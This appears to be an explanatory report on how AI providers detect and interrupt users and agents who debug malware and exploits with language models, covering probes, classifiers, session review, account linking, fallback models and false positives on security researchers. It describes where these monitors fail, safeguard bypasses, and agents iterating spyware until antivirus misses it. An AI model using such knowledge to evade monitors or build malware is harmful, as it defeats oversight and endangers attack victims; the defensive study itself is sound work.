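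In a laboratory, a person has to handle the equipment for the model and describe or photograph the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models helped 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, 5.2% of those with language models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from less likely to more than twice as likely.

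These results transfer poorly to software. Laboratory work depends on manual skill and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, both of which are hard to teach through text. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40% of the participants with language models never uploaded an image. Some feedback was also slow, with DNA sequencing results taking up to 24 hours. A person debugging a program doesn't need manual skill, and can copy the exact error in seconds and run the correction immediately.

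## Detecting repeated debugging of malware and exploits

For a provider that wants to restrict only suspicious accounts, the most visible sign to look for is a long run of failures and corrections. Ordinary programming also produces such runs, and an agent working on the booking website may hit thirty errors in an afternoon. A strong model writing malware may need only two corrections, so a search for long runs could miss it.

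### What a failure count leaves out

One way to judge a sign of misuse is to compare how often it appears in malicious and ordinary sessions. Suppose that 30% of malware-debugging sessions contain at least 20 failed runs, compared with 20% of ordinary coding sessions. Seeing 20 failures then multiplies the odds that a session involves malware by 30/20, or 1.5, which hardly helps because very few sessions involve malware to begin with. Now suppose that 10% of malware sessions include testing each new version against antivirus software, compared with one in 10,000 ordinary sessions. That sign multiplies the odds by 1,000. These figures are invented, but antivirus testing is probably the stronger sign in practice too, because all programmers make mistakes and few need to hide their programs from antivirus software.

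A detector therefore has to combine the failures with other evidence, starting with what the program does. For example, the program may copy saved passwords and send them to an outside address. To find this, the detector has to examine the whole program, not just the latest correction.

An exploit's target is also evidence of the user's intent. Testing it on a deliberately vulnerable practice server suggests study, while running it against a company's live website suggests an attack unless the company requested the test. A local copy of common software is ambiguous because attackers also practise on local copies.

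Changes between successive versions of a program can reveal what its author is trying to achieve. Ordinary debugging tends to end when the program works. If the author then produces ten more versions that do the same thing in a different form, they may be trying to get it past a security product.

Finally, the account's earlier work can change the meaning of the current session. A login page is unremarkable from someone who builds websites, and less so from someone who wrote a password-stealing program last week. Three hypothetical projects with the same number of failures show how the evidence fits together:

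| Evidence | Booking website | Exploit for a web server program | Password-stealing malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| What the program does | Takes bookings and payments | Gains control of a server | Copies saved passwords and sends them out |
| What it runs against | A payment company's test server | A local copy of the web server program | The author's own machine, then antivirus software |
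| How versions change | More tests pass | Each gets further into the target | Same function, different appearance |
| What the account built earlier | Other websites | Network scanning tools | A fake login page |

The malware project is fairly easy to recognise from this record, but the exploit project isn't, because a hired penetration tester would leave the same record.

### What the detector should look for

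A provider also has to decide which debugging it wants to stop. In a post on the cyber safeguards of its Fable 5 model, Anthropic sorts security work into four categories and says how it intends its classifiers to treat each:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, evading security software, malware "development, improvement, modification, or debugging" | Block |
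| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, moving through a network | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Ordinary debugging is thus classed as benign and malware debugging as prohibited, but the activity is the same, so the classifier has to identify what the user is debugging. The presence of malware doesn't by itself show misuse, because an analyst who takes a malicious program apart also runs it, gets errors and tries again. One useful difference is that the analyst's session ends with a better understanding of an existing program, while the malware developer's ends with a program that does more harm or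 is harder to detect.

Anthropic says that whether exploit work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation. The provider can't determine either from the code, so it has to rely on verified access or further inquiry.

Anthropic also concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, such as evading security software. It bans them anyway because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. The ban makes detection easier because it removes the need to judge the user's purpose, but it also makes work harder for defenders who need those techniques.

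The boundaries include what Anthropic calls a safety margin, meaning that a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid a block. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so some ordinary debugging will trigger the classifiers when it resembles security work. Anthropic counts these blocks as false positives and accepts them to catch more dangerous requests.

### Recording the loop

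All later stages depend on a record of what the agent did. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* recommends keeping such a record to detect misuse, but it mostly lists commercial products and doesn't explain how to tell malicious patterns from normal ones.

A useful log for detecting repeated debugging would contain each command the agent requested, the version of each file it ran, the result, any outside address it tried to contact, the account, and the time. The successive file versions matter most because a reviewer can compare them. A log of only error messages would look much the same for all three projects in the table above.

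A provider can trust the results and network traffic it records in its own sandbox, but a malicious customer can alter or omit results from their own machine. The model's output is harder to falsify because the provider generates it, so the provider should give more weight to the code the model wrote than to the customer's reports of running it.

### Cheap probes on the model's internal activity

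Having a second language model read every request could double a provider's costs if that model is as capable as the first. A cheaper option is a probe, a small classifier that works on the numbers the first model already computes internally as it processes text, so it adds almost nothing to the cost.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in its Gemini products. The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores. For n tokens, the average is (1/n) Σ w·x_j, where x_j is the list of the model's internal numbers for token j and w is a list of weights learned in training. The system raises a flag when the average passes a threshold.

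The simple probe averages over the whole input, so ten suspicious tokens among 900,000 ordinary ones barely change its result. It missed 99% of attacks in very long inputs. Kramár and colleagues instead chose a probe that computes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest result, which missed 3% of those attacks. The difference matters for coding agents, whose requests can become very long.

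They compared the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they had instructed to classify the same prompts:

| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security requests wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations of several turns wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
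| Attacks in very long inputs missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that emerge over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that a model had rewritten to disguise them missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe was roughly as accurate overall and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. It did worst when the harm emerged gradually or was disguised, and both are likely in a malicious debugging session. Kramár and colleagues set its threshold by giving a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times the weight of one on a harmless security request, which favors ordinary users over people doing legitimate security work.

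Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. The system used the probe's classification when the score was clearly high or low, and sent the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower error rate than Flash alone, though these estimates are very uncertain.

The study tested probes only on prompts, not on the model's answers, and didn't examine whether a probe could flag misuse partway through an agent's run. An agent's execution feedback returns to the model as input, so the same kind of probe could process it, but nobody has shown how well that would work on a long series of small corrections. Kramár and colleagues also say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

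### A classifier that reads the whole exchange

Requests that a probe escalates need a more careful reading. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to do this. Its predecessor used separate classifiers for the user's request and the model's answer, and attackers could get past it with answers that looked harmless without the request. The new system uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it, in batches while the model is still writing.

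The same approach should help with small corrections to a malicious program, because the earlier conversation may show what they repair.

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the old pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier, then added earlier stages that need less compute. Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to dangerous questions from each version. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight test questions.

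| System | Computing cost, with the old system as 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

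In the final system, a probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to the classifier. The system then combines their scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier. Keeping the probe's score helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% more computation.

Training such a probe raises a difficulty that also applies to debugging. Each training conversation has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score the conversation while it is still going on. A harmful conversation and a harmless one may begin identically, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% during that shared opening, even though nothing in it is harmful yet.

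Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the scores over 16 tokens and weighting each position in the conversation differently in training. The weight is proportional to exp(z/τ), where z is the averaged score at that position and τ controls how unequal the weights are. Positions that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can give an innocent opening a low score without penalty. A confident false alarm gets a large weight and so a large penalty. A detector for malware projects could use the same approach, because the first rounds of such a project often look like those of any other project.

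Anthropic ran the final system on a month of real traffic to its Sonnet 4.5 model in a shadow deployment. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found two in the single exchange classifier in 226,000 attempts, so the tests don't clearly show that the final system is safer. However, it uses about one-fortieth of the compute with no obvious loss of protection.

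Those results concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask about by accident. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful cyber requests, by contrast, closely resemble valuable defensive ones and even ordinary coding. A malware classifier would probably raise more false alarms or miss more attacks than the weapons classifier did.

Small error rates also add up over a long session. If a system wrongly flagged 0.05% of requests and its errors were independent, a legitimate session with 200 requests would have a 9.5% chance of at least one flag. At the Gemini probe's 0.7% error rate on coding requests, the chance would be 75%. Real errors aren't independent, because the requests in a session share most of their text, so some legitimate sessions would get many flags and others none. A flag on a single request is therefore better used to start a closer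 review than to treat the whole session as misuse.

### Reviewing a session, with a model and then a person

A session reviewer is a language model that receives the log and judges the work as a whole. It can assess whether the program has become more harmful since the first version, what the failures had in common, and whether the user's description of the project matches the code. These things are often impossible to determine from a single exchange.

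The compute a reviewer uses depends on how often it rereads the log. If each round adds one page, a reviewer that rereads everything after each of 100 rounds reads 1 + 2 + ... + 100 = 5,050 pages. One that rereads after every tenth round reads 10 + 20 + ... + 100 = 550 pages, but it may notice a problem up to nine rounds late. The provider can reduce compute further by storing the results of earlier reading, or by reviewing only sessions flagged by a probe, which uses less compute. Reviewing only flagged sessions saves the most, but the reviewer never receives the sessions that the probe misses.

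No published study measures how accurately such a reviewer identifies malware debugging. The reviewer's main weakness is probably that it has no independent knowledge of the user. It can see that a session contains exploit development and that the user claims to be a tester, but it can't confirm this claim with the client.

Human investigators can look outside the conversation to check whether a sample has appeared in a public malware database, whether a web address belongs to a known criminal group, or whether another company has seen the same activity. Guru and colleagues found the 832 banned accounts in their study using automated safeguards and investigations by Anthropic's threat intelligence team. They don't say how many accounts each method found, so the study can't show how much the investigators added.

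Human review is slow and expensive, so the earlier stages have to discard nearly everything. A team might be able to read 500 flagged exchanges, but not the 55,000 that the probe escalated. Reviewers also need to see the session surrounding the flagged lines.

### Turns, sessions, accounts and linked accounts

An attacker can spread a project over many requests, sessions or accounts so that each part looks harmless. The amount of activity a detector analyzes together therefore matters as much as how accurately it analyzes that activity.

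A single turn, meaning one request and its answer, is enough to detect misuse when the user openly asks for malware. A whole session shows how a program develops. An account's history can connect a program written on Monday with a fake login page made on Thursday. Linked accounts can connect the work of someone who opens a new account for each conversation, as the developer in OpenAI's ScopeCreep case did.

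In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested how much account history helps in detecting misuse. They created difficult biology and cybersecurity questions that well-protected models refused to answer, then simulated attackers who sought the same knowledge through less suspicious questions. For comparison, they simulated honest users who asked similar questions derived from material the models answer freely.

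A detector that read one prompt at a time did poorly. Llama Guard, an open-weight safety classifier from Meta, had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.60, which rose to 0.76 after training on examples of this kind of attack. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing would get 0.5.

If a monitor remembers only a user's latest prompts, harmless activity soon pushes the important ones out. Brown and colleagues scored each prompt and kept the 30 most suspicious from a history of up to 400. A language model then read those 30 and judged the user. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the smaller, specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The extra history apparently helps little unless the judge is good at connecting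 pieces of evidence.

The approach needs little storage and computation, since it keeps a few prompts per user and adds one model call. However, false alarms rose considerably for every classifier when harmful prompts made up a small share of a user's activity. The test also used questions and answers, not code that an agent ran and revised. In a debugging project, most corrections would score low and drop out of memory. The stored prompts might still show what the program is, but not that the user had spent three days making it work.

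### Counting the parts of an attack

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) take a different approach to account history. They argue that a detector can't predict which harmless-looking piece will matter later, so it shouldn't keep only the most suspicious ones. They also argue for tracking what the model has produced rather than what the user says it is for, because users can easily lie about that.

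Magnet starts with a list of attacks that experts have divided into components. After each session, a language model marks which components the assistant's output contains. Magnet flags an account when the output across all its sessions contains enough different components of any one attack.

Suppose that an attack has five components and the threshold is three. Over four sessions, an account produces these rows:

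| Session | Components produced | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 of 5 |
| 3 | 1 0 0 1 0 | 2 of 5 |
| 4 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 3 of 5, flagged |

The harmless second session doesn't weaken the evidence, and the component repeated in the third session doesn't count twice. The flag also lists the components and the sessions that produced them, so a reviewer can check why it was raised.

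Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two alternatives on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. The other, related to the method Brown and colleagues used, kept the 20 messages that most resembled known attacks and judged them together. Precision is the share of flags that were correct, recall is the share of attacks detected, and F1 combines the two into one score.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
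|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | About 95%, calculated from the other two figures | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Checking sessions separately missed more than half the attacks, though its flags were rarely wrong. Both methods that connect sessions found far more. Magnet's advantage over the simpler alternative is small. If about half the scenarios were attacks, the difference in recall is roughly five attacks. Magnet performed better than the alternative when the researchers filled an account's history with repeated material. At the highest level of repetition, it found 66% of attacks, compared with 43% for the alternative.

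The evaluation covered only phishing and making an incendiary device, not malware. It assumed one account per attacker and didn't test attackers who adapt to the detector. Magnet can recognise only attacks that experts have already listed. The harmless scenarios came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts, so the 95% precision is weak evidence of how Magnet would classify a security professional whose daily work produces many of the same components as an attack.

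Magnet's totals never go down, so this problem gets worse over time. A penetration tester who uses the same account for two years may eventually produce every component of several attacks. A provider could let old components expire, but that would also help a patient attacker. The provider could also set a higher threshold for verified users, but the detector would then depend on the quality of the identity check.

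Magnet also doesn't measure debugging. Once a session has produced a component, thirty more rounds of work on it don't change the row. The detector may also fail to distinguish a broken component from a working one, because it reads the assistant's output and not the results of running it. A loop-level version could record when each component first ran successfully, which would show that the account had moved from drafts to a working program. That would require reliable execution feedback, which a provider has only when it runs the code.

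Linking accounts makes every mistake more serious. Isak and Dressman suggest that payment details, device characteristics or network addresses could replace the account name, but they leave this to future work. People share some of these, especially network addresses. Suppose that 50 honest colleagues use one address and that each has a 10% chance of having produced any given component. One person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having produced all five, but the chance that the group has produced all five between them is about 97%. A provider should therefore want several independent links before it combines histories.

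### What providers noticed in agent-run campaigns

Threat reports give some idea of how detection works outside experiments. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity, which it had to investigate before it could identify it as an espionage campaign. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets. By the time Anthropic acted, the group had broken into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries.

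Guru and colleagues later compared this group with other banned accounts using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. The group received the maximum risk score of 100 but had used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had each used about as many, and several low-risk accounts had used more. Across all 832 accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with risk (0.27).

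The group stood out because its agent linked the stages of an attack and decided what to do next. Anthropic is developing signals to detect this behavior, including long sequences of actions without human direction and changes of course the model makes on its own. Ordinary coding agents also work through long sequences unaided, so these signals will need the same supporting evidence that a count of failures does.

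These findings don't contradict the idea behind Magnet, which counts progress towards a particular attack rather than techniques in general, but they suggest that a list of components will miss part of what makes an agent dangerous. The study included only banned accounts, so it can't show which signs separate attackers from honest users. For example, 84% of the accounts were used to seek help with evading defences. Evasion is therefore a poor guide to which attackers are most dangerous, though it could still be an excellent way to tell attackers from honest users.

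The clearest case of malicious debugging comes from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. A Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the program, and they were designed to continue until it went undetected. The human operator intervened mainly to adjust the instructions that drove this process.

The malware in this loop could run perfectly and still fail, because the test was whether antivirus software recognised it. A detector that counted error messages or failed runs would have missed the loop. The other evidence was much stronger: the program was spyware, the group was testing it against antivirus software, each version did the same job in a different form, and the group had also used AI to build a phishing platform and tools for managing stolen accounts.

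Account history would have been less useful in another case from the same report. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group stole customers' AI access keys during break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Activity under a stolen key appears to come from its owner, who may have years of legitimate work on record. A sudden change in what the account does, or where its requests come from, would be a better sign of misuse than the total of what it has built.

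Isak and Dressman cite reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Gambit Security in which attackers refined harmful outputs across several accounts, sessions or models. If the models belong to different companies, no single provider has the whole record. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its cases with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Such sharing can help others recognise the same group, but it usually happens after the misuse.

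The September report found no malicious cyber activity on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards than the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that the attackers used. This may mean the safeguards work, but it could equally mean that attackers chose models with fewer restrictions, or that Anthropic didn't detect the attackers who got past the safeguards.

The report also shows how little time a detector may have. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

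## Interrupting a flagged session in time

A provider can stop a flagged attack only if it acts before the attacker finishes. This requires D + R < F, where D is the time from the start of the attack until the provider detects it, R is the time the provider then takes to respond, and F is the time the attacker needs to finish.

An agent that takes a minute per round needs about eight minutes to finish the example program with five faults. If the provider bans the account after 24 hours, the attacker can finish up to 1,440/8 = 180 such programs one after another, or 18,000 with 100 agents in parallel. A classifier that acts on the third of the eight rounds stops the agent before the first program works.

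Eight minutes is only an average, so a response at a fixed point catches some loops and misses others. If each round has a 0.6 chance of fixing one fault, nobody can finish in fewer than five rounds, but the odds then shift quickly:

| Provider acts after | Chance that the attacker has already finished |
|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 0% |
| 5 rounds | 8% |
| 6 rounds | 23% |
| 8 rounds | 59% |
| 10 rounds | 83% |
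| 12 rounds | 94% |

A session reviewer that rereads the log only every ten rounds would be too late for most of these loops, however accurate it was. If the code runs on the attacker's machine, the provider also has to block the last correction before sending it, because the provider can't take code back once it has been sent.

Slower work gives the provider more time to interrupt. A human relay at ten minutes a round needs about 83 minutes per program, so it can finish about 17 programs before a ban at 24 hours. Some exploits take even a strong agent much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra built a working exploit for a hardened operating system within 12 hours. If it took the full 12 hours, a provider checking hourly would have had about a dozen chances to interrupt, while one checking daily could have been too late.

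A late ban does little to stop malware that already works, because the attacker can copy it freely. It does more against a long campaign. The criminals who used a stolen key to attack other organisations for about three weeks would have needed a new one if it had been banned after the first day. Session records can also help investigators find the attacker's servers and other victims. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that banned users may return under new identities. It also says that false alarms can delay the discovery of real attackers, because reviewers have to work through them first.

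### Seven responses

| Response | Effect on an attacker | Effect on a wrongly flagged user |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing one step | Loses one answer, keeps the code and can try again | Loses one answer |
| Ending the session | Loses the model's record of the work, but can take the code to a new session | May lose a long job halfway through |
| Withholding tool results | Has to guess what failed, unless something else shows whether the program works | The agent has to guess too, and may deliver faulty code |
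| Slowing the account | Needs longer for every program | Waits longer, perhaps for unrelated work too |
| Handing the request to a fallback model | Continues with weaker help | Gets an answer, perhaps a worse one |
| Suspending the account | Has to get another account | Loses everything that depends on the service |
| Reporting to authorities | Can finish the current loop, but may later face arrest or lose servers | May face an investigation over innocent work |

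An automated system can refuse a step within seconds, and a mistaken refusal does an honest user little harm. An attacker also loses little, because trying again is usually free. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It charges only in the categories where false alarms are rarest, which don't include cybersecurity, so someone testing the limits of the cyber safeguards pays nothing for these early refusals.

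Withholding results cut an attacker's success from 88% to 28% in the earlier calculation, but only because something else limited the attacker to four tries.

Slowing an account increases F, which gives slower kinds of review a chance to work. If investigators need an hour, each round of the five-fault loop has to take about 7.2 minutes instead of one for the loop to last that long. An honest developer whose agent hits thirty errors would then wait more than three extra hours, so slowing should be reserved for accounts that already look suspicious.

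OpenAI's early guidance on its GPT-5.6 models described checks that slow accounts as a side effect. After an account sent many risky cyber or biology requests, OpenAI could temporarily run extra checks on everything the account sent to two of the models, on any subject, and new risky activity extended this period. OpenAI gave no figure for the delay. A later version of the guidance, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, leaves out the account-wide checks, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still uses them.

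Suspension hinders an attacker more, but it can also hurt people who share the account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary suspensions for API developers. Once suspicious activity passes a threshold, requests return an error, and the customer can appeal to regain access before a seven-day period ends. If a company gives each end user an identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole company may lose access. The review and warnings protect innocent users, but they lengthen R, and a warned attacker can hurry to finish.

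OpenAI also rejects individual suspicious requests from API customers whose data it doesn't retain, sometimes in the middle of an answer. It presumably does this because it has fewer records to examine later.

Reporting to authorities is too slow to interrupt a loop. It can reach attackers that a ban can't, such as a group that returns with new accounts, but a mistaken report could seriously harm an innocent person, so a human should check the evidence first. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to notify the appropriate US government bodies of significant misuse patterns, but it didn't say when it would report an individual.

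A provider can use several of these responses in turn. It could pause or refuse a step on weak evidence, slow the account while someone investigates, and suspend it once the evidence is strong.

### OpenAI's move from rerouting to blocking

When OpenAI began rerouting suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 in February 2026, it checked whole accounts. It planned to check individual requests in most cases because it recognised that verified access wouldn't suit everyone. A request-level check is less disruptive for a developer who triggers one false alarm, because their next request can go back to the stronger model, but so can an attacker's. If the check covered only the latest request, an attacker would have the stronger model for most of their debugging, so the check has to cover the conversation as well.

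OpenAI's published design for handling misuse of Astra works at both levels and blocks harmful answers instead of rerouting them. In higher-risk uses, according to OpenAI, classifiers monitor the model's internal activity for signs that it is about to produce something harmful. If they find any, the system pauses the answer while a separate check runs, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. The user receives nothing more during the pause, so a longer check doesn't give an attacker more of the answer. Every conversation also passes through a two-stage monitor that can block responses.

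Accounts that pass a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. OpenAI can then add monitoring, tighten the blocking, invite the user to apply for verified access, restrict the most advanced capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that for accounts the company considers higher risk, the model itself refuses a broader range of cyber work, including most dual-use work that the standard policy allows. This stricter setting applies from the first round of an attacker's next project, before any classifier has had time to recognise it.

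Astra also has a separate monitor for agents that act outside their user's instructions. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes, as OpenAI acknowledges. It can pause or end a conversation, but it can't pause certain API requests because nothing links them to a conversation. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Codex users may be asked to review a flagged action, whereas a task run through the API is stopped. The monitor probably does little to prevent misuse, since a malicious user can approve the flagged action.

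### Anthropic's handover to Opus 4.8

Anthropic redirects requests for offensive cyber work from Fable 5, Opus 5 and their successors, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, to the older Opus 4.8. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. In a debugging loop, this should include the errors from each run, which an attacker can't easily disguise without removing information the model needs.

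When a classifier blocks a request, Claude reruns it on Opus 4.8, a weaker model, in the same conversation. The rest of the conversation stays on that model by default, including any small corrections that follow. The user can switch back, but the original request may trigger another switch if it is still in the conversation. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

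On the API, a blocked request stops unless the developer has set up a fallback. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes how to set one up on Anthropic's servers or in the developer's own software. An unattended agent can then continue on a weaker model without anyone noticing the change at the time.

Fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions trigger a fallback, according to an Anthropic figure cited in Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions on Opus 5.

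### Whether a fallback model breaks the loop

A fallback model can also debug. Suppose the stronger model works on the five-fault program for two rounds before the handover and fixes 1.2 faults on average. If the fallback fixes a fault with probability 0.4 per round instead of 0.6, it needs about 9.5 more rounds to fix the remaining 3.8. The attacker then finishes after about 11.5 rounds instead of 8.3, a delay of about three minutes.

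OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex and a version of its fallback, GPT-5.2-thinking, on attacks that run through several stages in an emulated network. Irregular tested them on challenges grouped by skill:

| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-stage attacks, scenarios with results for both | 10 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Network attack simulation | 86% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 72% | 80% |
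| Evading defences | 53% | 53% |

OpenAI gives overall pass rates of 80% and 47% for the multi-stage attacks. The 47% includes as failures four scenarios for which OpenAI lists no GPT-5.2-thinking result, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks. Irregular ran the two models in different scaffolds, which may explain why the older one did better. Even so, the results suggest that this fallback would hinder a long intrusion more than the debugging of a single exploit.

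Anthropic found something similar after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards in June. In one case, Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic reports that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Opus 4.8 and the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sends those requests to Opus 4.8. Because Opus 4.8 can produce the demonstration too, any protection has to come from its own safeguards, which can also block requests.

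Falling back to a weaker model breaks the loop when the project contains a fault that the weaker model can't fix. This fits Anthropic's stated purpose for Fable 5's safeguards, which is to block abilities found only in its Mythos-class models. A fallback offers less protection against common malware, and the malicious cyber activity in Anthropic's September threat report took place on the company's less capable models.

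Refusing outright would gain little over falling back to a weaker model if the customer can open that model directly. A refusal would still stop an unattended agent until a person or program resubmitted the work, which matters most to an attacker running many agents overnight. To deny the weaker model's help too, the provider has to restrict the account on every model it offers.

### Telling the user or acting silently

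Anthropic shows a notice when the model changes and labels each response with the model that wrote it. OpenAI first showed notices for GPT-5.3-Codex only in a test version of its command-line agent, and other versions were to follow within days. API customers could see the responding model in their logs. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let users choose whether to retry a delayed request on a weaker model and said this control would not switch them without notice.

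Telling users when their session is handed to a weaker model is fair to those who have done nothing wrong. A developer who doesn't know about the handover may blame their own code for the worse results, or rely on a security review without realizing that the weaker model wrote it. They also can't report a mistaken handover if they never learn about it.

But a notice lets an attacker test ways past the safeguards, because it shows which attempts the provider caught. More detailed feedback helps the attacker more. OpenAI told outside testers which stage of Astra's safeguards had blocked them, and says this let them probe for weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would. The four testing companies still found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

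Attackers can notice a safeguard even if it acts silently, because a refusal is obvious and an attacker who runs the code can see that the corrections have become worse. A reasonable compromise is to tell users that a safeguard acted and which model answered, but not which line or signal triggered it. Honest users then know enough to appeal, though they may find it hard to tell what to change.

Silence is easier to justify while investigators are still identifying a group, since a notice may prompt the group to destroy evidence or move to another provider. The risk of waiting depends on where the code runs. If it runs in a provider's sandbox with no network access, investigators can watch for a while at limited risk, as long as they keep the finished program from leaving the sandbox. If the agent is working on the attacker's own machine, every minute of watching may give the attacker another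 round of the agent's loop.

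## Measuring and reducing harm to legitimate users

When attackers are rare, most of the people a detector flags are innocent, even if the detector seldom makes mistakes. Suppose a provider handles 10 million coding sessions a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector flags 75 of the malicious sessions (a recall of 75%) and about 10,000 of the innocent ones (a false-positive rate of 0.1%). Only 75 of the roughly 10,075 flags are correct, a precision of 0.7%.

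Suspending every flagged account would punish about 133 honest users for each attacker. Re-examining the flagged sessions in a second stage would greatly reduce this harm. A second stage with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would keep about 68 of the malicious sessions and 100 of the innocent ones, raising precision to 40%.

That figure assumes that the two stages make their mistakes independently, and they may not. Both read the same code, and if they learned from similar examples, whatever misled the first is likely to mislead the second. The 10,000 innocent sessions aren't a random sample either, because they are the ones that looked most like attacks. If the second stage wrongly flagged 20% of these hard cases instead of 1%, most of the improvement would disappear:

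| | Malicious sessions flagged | Innocent sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 75 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| Second stage, independent errors | 68 | 100 | 40% |
| Second stage, 20% of hard cases wrongly flagged | 68 | 2,000 | 3% |

A second stage that uses different evidence, such as the account's history, should repeat fewer of the first stage's mistakes.

An average false-positive rate also doesn't show which users are flagged most often. Suppose the rate across a service is 0.1%, but security work, which makes up 1% of the innocent sessions, receives half of the 10,000 false flags. A security researcher then has a 5% chance of a false flag in each session, and at five sessions a day gets one about every four working days. Another developer with the same workload gets one about every year and a half.

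### Who gets flagged

Among legitimate users, security researchers are the most exposed, partly because providers block some of their work on purpose. Anthropic intends to block high-risk work on Fable 5, including bug bounties, and classes incident response and log analysis as benign. Yet Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that his routine incident response, detection and basic forensic work was automatically switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8.

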